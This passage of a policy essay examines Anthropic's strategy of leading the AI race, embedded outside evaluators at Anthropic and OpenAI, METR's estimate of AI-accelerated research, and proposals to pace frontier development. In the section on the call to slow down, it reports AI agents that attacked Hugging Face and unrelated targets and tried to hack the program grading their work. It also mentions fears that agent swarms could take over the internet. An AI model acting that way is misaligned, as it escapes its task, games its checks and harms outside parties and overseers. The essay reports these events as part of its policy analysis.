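| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Hard to estimate | Depends on whether its proposals become law |
| Refusing some military uses | Federal contracts | May discourage others from refusing |
| Supporting export controls | Small, since Anthropic buys chips | OpenAI has stopped supporting them, according to Mowshowitz |
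| Turning away Chinese-owned companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue | No frontier developer had the same ban by December 2025 |
| Publishing long risk reports and model cards | Staff time and awkward admissions | Some laws now require similar reports |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | A valuable stake | None that is clear |

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and does not think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic's decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Even on Amodei's account, the list offers much more evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for its principles than that competitors then did the same. The clearest effect required a legislature to act. It came through California's SB 53, and Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law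 than the one that passed.

In the same reply, Amodei attributed many of the things Calvin disliked to the race to the top. He wrote that its forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and that he had learned this lesson repeatedly. Constantin reported that Amodei said the strategy works only at the frontier, which is a stronger claim than Amodei made.

The remark about second place makes the stronger claim. Calvin attributed it to Anthropic and dated it after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Amodei contradicted it in the footnote to his November essay, writing that the strategy "just doesn't work quite as powerfully" for a company that is not leading. Within a few weeks, he had described the difference in influence between leading and not leading as both large and small. The larger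 that difference is, the more extra speed it might justify.

### What a leader can do

Anthropic's oldest reason for building large models is that its safety research needs them. The 2023 essay added that a company has to learn to put new safety research into products quickly, which an institute without products cannot practice.

These are good reasons to work close to the frontier, but weaker reasons to be first. In the essay, Anthropic worried about safety researchers who worked only with systems "far behind the frontier", and a company two months behind is not in that position. The research argument also gives a developer little reason to sell its models, since Anthropic studied the first Claude for months without selling it. A developer does need enough revenue to pay for the next model, but it doesn't need to outsell everyone else.

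The argument about governments depends more on commercial success. CA23, who posted a long critique of Anthropic's strategy on LessWrong on November 29, agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. An official checking whether a rule is workable will want to hear from a company that would have to follow it. Large customers may also learn what to demand from what the market leader provides.

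Yet a company does not need the best model to be consulted. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six companies that signed the White House accord. They include Meta and xAI, neither of which was leading, and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Being in the lead also did not prevent the government from shutting down Anthropic's models in June.

Access to officials can also serve the company. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The draft bill gives that suspicion some support, since it would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse.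 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was putting its business first. Lawmakers may listen more to a leading company, but it brings them its commercial interests along with its advice on safety.

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) makes a different case for leading, one that does not depend on persuading anyone. He would prefer a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he suggests that the companies that take the danger seriously could stop just short of superintelligence and use their whole lead to work on making it safe, resuming only when a less careful company was about to overtake them. Stopping late would let them use very advanced AI in the safety research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that cannot agree to pause.

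Under this plan, a careful company has only as much time to work with as its lead over its rivals, so a company six months ahead has six months. Alexander's argument is therefore the best one for being ahead rather than just close. But only the lead over careless companies matters. Alexander allows for two careful companies that pause together and share a two-month lead over the rest. If OpenAI would join such a pause, Anthropic gains little by beating it, and trying to could leave the two companies with less trust in each other when they need to stop.

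According to CA23, Anthropic is following roughly this plan, and it probably won't work. Given the situation in November 2026, CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, which would be a short time to solve problems that researchers have not solved in years. CA23 also calls the plan's last step a gamble. Anthropic would finish building a superintelligence and use it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive action meant to end the danger from AI for good.

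### Influence from behind

Anthropic was not in the lead when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its best model, Claude 2, was substantially weaker than GPT-4, and its revenue for the whole year was $41 million. The policy still became a model for the industry. Interpretability, Amodei's favorite example of a practice that spread, had also reached other companies by late 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller than it is now.

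Rivals have been less willing to copy Anthropic since it took the lead. They did not match its ban on Chinese-owned customers, and some used its biology filters as a selling point against it. This is not a fair test of leadership, because the later practices cost more than the early ones. A leader may well be better at spreading expensive practices than a follower would have been. But supporting Amodei's lesson would require an example of a practice that competitors ignored while Anthropic was behind and adopted once it was ahead, and neither the policy nor interpretability is one.

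Organizations without a frontier model have also shaped the industry's norms. ARC Evals developed the idea behind Anthropic's policy, and governments at the Seoul summit got 16 companies to promise to publish frameworks. Both relied on developers to carry out their proposals. The success of ARC Evals suggests that a small, careful developer could have been enough, but it does not show that the industry could have done without a careful developer, because ARC Evals needed at least one company to go first.

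The earlier formula for weighing influence against acceleration can show why the difference between first and second place matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's influence would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent if it were in first place and by 8 percent if it were a close second. The acceleration it causes would raise the risk by 6 percent in first place and by 3 percent in second.

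| Position | Calculation | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 × 1.06 = 0.954 | Down 4.6 percent |
| Close second | 0.92 × 1.03 = 0.948 | Down 5.2 percent |

Anthropic makes the world safer in both cases, and has more influence on its rivals from first place, but it would still do better to stay second. So Amodei could be right that the strategy has worked overall and still be wrong to lead. Leading would be the safer choice if the gap in influence were larger. For example, if Anthropic could cut the risk by only 5 percent from second place, the result there would be 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.979.

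A company also cannot choose its position exactly. If it aims to be a close second, it may fall behind, lose customers and staff, and never recover. That risk is a reason to aim a little higher than it would based on the numbers alone. This reason was much stronger for Anthropic in 2023, when it was small, than when it had just raised $79 billion.

### A reason to accelerate every time

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but sees that sincerity as part of the problem. Zarkesh argues that employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise that keeps it ahead looks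 justified.

Zarkesh saw the company's strategy change in this direction. Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable. Next it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make any decision that might cause it to fall behind. The letter gives two examples of safety measures that gave way to competition. One is the promise to pause. The other is a decision, later reversed, to end "zero data retention", under which Anthropic does not keep customers' data.

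The same belief can distort how Anthropic sees other companies. Its case for leading rests partly on not trusting anyone else to lead, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, particularly OpenAI. Zarkesh felt this personally: "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". The belief could also make Anthropic more hesitant to accept an agreement to slow down that favored a competitor.

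Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to warn the public. Zarkesh also praises its recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh thinks Anthropic significantly accelerated the race, both by pushing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Chinese developers also learned from its models. Zarkesh finds the company's net effect hard to justify.

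The letter is one person's view, and people who have just left a company often judge it more harshly. But Zarkesh worked at Anthropic during this period, had little obvious to gain by criticizing it, and describes a mechanism that outside observers also noticed. One commentary, excerpted on Molly White's website under *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, argues that Anthropic sincerely believes nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision, policy after policy". On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, joined a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", according to the nonprofit's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

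Any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason this way. Amodei did so at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before others caught up. GPT-3 followed, and it drew researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies toward larger models. OpenAI did not keep its lead, and it is now a rival that Anthropic wants to stay ahead of.

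Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares argues that a company that makes this choice must also do everything in its power "to *change the circumstances*" that seem to require it. By this standard, helping to pass SB 53 and Amodei's call for a slower industry count in Anthropic's favor, while the draft bill counts against it.

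CA23's critique concedes more to Anthropic than its conclusion suggests. CA23 grants that lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve, and that Anthropic has one of the few complete plans for achieving it, which might even be the best available if the risk of AI pursuing its own goals is negligible. CA23 also grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that people's moral failings are a possible reason for Anthropic to want power. Only two of the six concessions, on policy influence and on competitors' safety practices, concern the race to the top, and neither requires Anthropic to have the best model.

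Anthropic could answer the charge that its premise excuses everything by saying in advance when it would accept falling behind. It could promise, for example, not to release a model far ahead of any rival's unless the release brought a named safety benefit, or to slow its own research whenever its lead exceeded a certain number of months. The first promise in the policy's appendix comes closest to this, but it expires once Anthropic's lead is no longer significant, so it never requires the company to fall behind.

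## Outside evaluators and the call to slow down in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. By mid-November Anthropic had evaluators in its offices and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations. The dates and many of the terms are public, so it is easier to test whether a rival copied Anthropic here than it is with safety frameworks or biological safeguards.

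### The call for a slower pace

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That summer the public learned that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In his September essay, Amodei said he wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the agents in this incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the scale that version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy called a catastrophe. He said similar but less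 severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter, which he linked to. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without stopping training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

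Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

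Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Supporting a general slowdown commits a company to little until someone works out the rules. The proposal for outside evaluators was more concrete, and a rival could copy it immediately.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 28 | AI company employees publish their letter |
| August 12 | METR staff begin a study inside Anthropic |
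| By September 12 | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators |
| September 12 | Altman makes the same pledge for OpenAI |
| September 22 | OpenAI publishes its principles for outside assessors |
| September 29 | Companies sign the White House accord |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration |
| November 10 | Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met |
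| November 16 | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It was also working on narrower terms with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

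OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests |
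| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

The nonprofit Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

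The limits on talking to staff are a particular weakness. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees are the people who "tell you what you're missing."

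METR works at both companies, which allows a more direct comparison. At OpenAI it will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Its access at Anthropic is much broader.

Goodfire's work looks less like an outside assessment, because Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work but welcomes the help and calls all four organizations good choices.

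### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Altman probably copied Anthropic's promise. Anthropic made it first, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response. Altman also used Amodei's phrase "employee-like access". He could have described outside testing in many other ways, so the shared wording is better evidence of copying than anything in the two companies' safety frameworks.

OpenAI also faced other pressures. The employees' letter came before both pledges and may explain why Altman supported a slower pace, but it does not explain the choice of evaluators. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger explanation, because OpenAI's own agents had carried it out, which gave the company an urgent reason to promise more scrutiny.

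The White House accord came 17 days after Altman's pledge, so it probably did not prompt the pledge, but it may have prompted the agreements. According to Anthropic, the signatories promised to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Anthropic's October announcement cited both its own pledge and the accord. Amodei's essay may have influenced the accord, but the White House could have got the idea from evaluators, who were also asking for it.

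On the day of the accord, Apollo Research published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. When the paper came out, Apollo had already spent a couple of months preparing to do embedded work.

OpenAI had also let outsiders study its internal systems before Anthropic made its pledge. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, as part of a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents and found weaknesses in it.

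OpenAI would probably have signed up some outside assessors by the end of 2026 whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic mainly got Altman to promise more than that, and OpenAI has not yet delivered the additional part of that promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only ten days after the pledge, OpenAI was asking for time to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the promise lasts.

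The promise was still useful because critics could judge the November program against Altman's own words, and OpenAI had to explain the gap to a national news organization. Without the promise, the program might have looked generous, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

The race to the top does less well when judged by how much a safety measure burdens the company that adopts it. Outside evaluators take up staff time and could leak secrets or publish something embarrassing, but they do not force a company to delay a model. Amodei's second step would force a delay, and he did not expect companies to take it alone.

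### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic was about the danger Amodei had put first in his essay. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge, so he was partly pledging something Anthropic had already started.

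METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

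METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the extra speed. If progress was twice as fast, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in daily work. A model's "effective compute" grows through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each normally triples in a year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed then brings an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain, which normally takes three years.

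Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work speeds up progress on methods by a smaller factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally. In that model, making methods improve two to three times as fast requires labor to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labor has to speed up about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

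Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate for a company whose strategy depends on not speeding up its rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

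Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The check would have shown how far the company was using its position at the frontier for safety, one of its main reasons for being there.

The estimate does not measure how much Anthropic has sped up the field, because OpenAI and others have automated their research as well. But it makes it more important to compare Anthropic's influence with any acceleration it causes. If AI can now double the pace of progress, a company that pushes its rivals to automate their research sooner may do far more harm than one that pushes them to release a chatbot sooner.

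### Crossing the research threshold

METR's work also showed how much a company's own account can leave out. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the overall speedup might exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

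Anthropic's policy sets its AI research threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the previous report, writing that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of newer evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to its review, though it had no power to block anything.

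Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, five days after METR published its estimate. METR's findings may have influenced the decision. Anthropic must have seen the report before publication to redact it, and on November 2 it had already told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed the threshold. Because the policy also counts expected progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without settling whether the current figure was slightly above or below two.

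At that point, version 3.4 of the policy required Anthropic only to continue its own security projects, record-keeping and tests, not to stop or slow down.

Anthropic did more than this voluntarily. Zarkesh, the former employee who criticized its strategy, credited the company with delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. On November 30 Amodei wrote that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. In his November essay he called these voluntary actions, which he hoped to formalize over time, first steps toward following the law he was proposing.

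The training delay is the most significant of these measures. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it could still use the model in its own research, whereas delaying a training run slows that research, although staff can continue working with existing models. The delay also goes further than Mowshowitz had expected. From the prospectus, he expected Anthropic to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but to slow down only alongside everyone else. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to maintain the delay, so its continuation depends on the same leaders whose judgment the old promise to pause was supposed to constrain.

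### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Every frontier developer would have to take in embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government would have powers to slow development at the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

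The speed limit would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They could continue their research with older models in the meantime. This would slow the feedback loop without stopping it and give evaluators time to look for problems before a flawed model could affect its successor.

A law like this would make a costly safeguard apply to everyone, which the race to the top has not done so far. Amodei still thought competition could spread good practices, but he now wanted a law to control the pace.

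### The dispute over perplexity

Any limit on the pace of AI needs a way to measure it. On November 22 OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned to predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. In mathematical terms, it is

exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

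Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

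The last objection is serious. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as writing software. The second stage can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions, so a company could stay under a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous system. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so another company's score on different text would not be comparable. Regulators would need a common set of texts that no developer had trained on.

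But Anthropic's index has weaknesses too. METR noted that models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests behind it, and its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. METR also calculated from OpenAI's data that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). This does not conflict with the figure of two, which was for a different company and a different kind of progress, but a limit based on one measure could be much stricter than a limit based on the other.

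The exchange was partly a competition in safety. OpenAI released information that companies usually guard, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign", and Anthropic released its own figures 12 days later. This supports the idea that rivals match one another's good practices, but since OpenAI went first, it doesn't show that the industry needs Anthropic to lead.

The dispute was also about who would set the rule. A perplexity limit would constrain a developer that makes most of its progress by training models to predict text more than a developer that relies on reinforcement learning. Each company therefore has a commercial interest in which measure is chosen. Kaplan's technical points are sound whatever his motives, but an independent body would be better placed than either company to choose the measure.

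### Who should set the pace?

Some critics think Anthropic's actions contradict its warnings. Eight days after Anthropic declared the research threshold met, the Center for AI Safety joined the statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it had warned about. The training delay is a partial answer to this charge. Amodei's fuller answer is that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the aim should be to build AI slowly enough to keep it safe.

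Anthropic has a mixed record by Nate Soares' standard, which is that a company in its position must do all it can to change the circumstances that force it to race. Amodei's essays, the evaluators and the delay all count in the company's favor. The redactions count against it to some extent, because lawmakers who cannot see the strongest evidence of acceleration have less reason to act on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. This seems a sensible compromise, since legislators could read the evidence without rivals learning from it.

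Others object to the companies' influence over the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some basis, because large developers can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company that only wanted an advantage would be unlikely to seek. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

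On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for good reasons. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

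The legal risk affects some safety practices much more than others. A company can bring in outside evaluators or publish its perplexity figures on its own, and a rival can do the same without any agreement. Slowing down carries more risk because each company wants an assurance that the others will slow down too, and giving that assurance could break the law.
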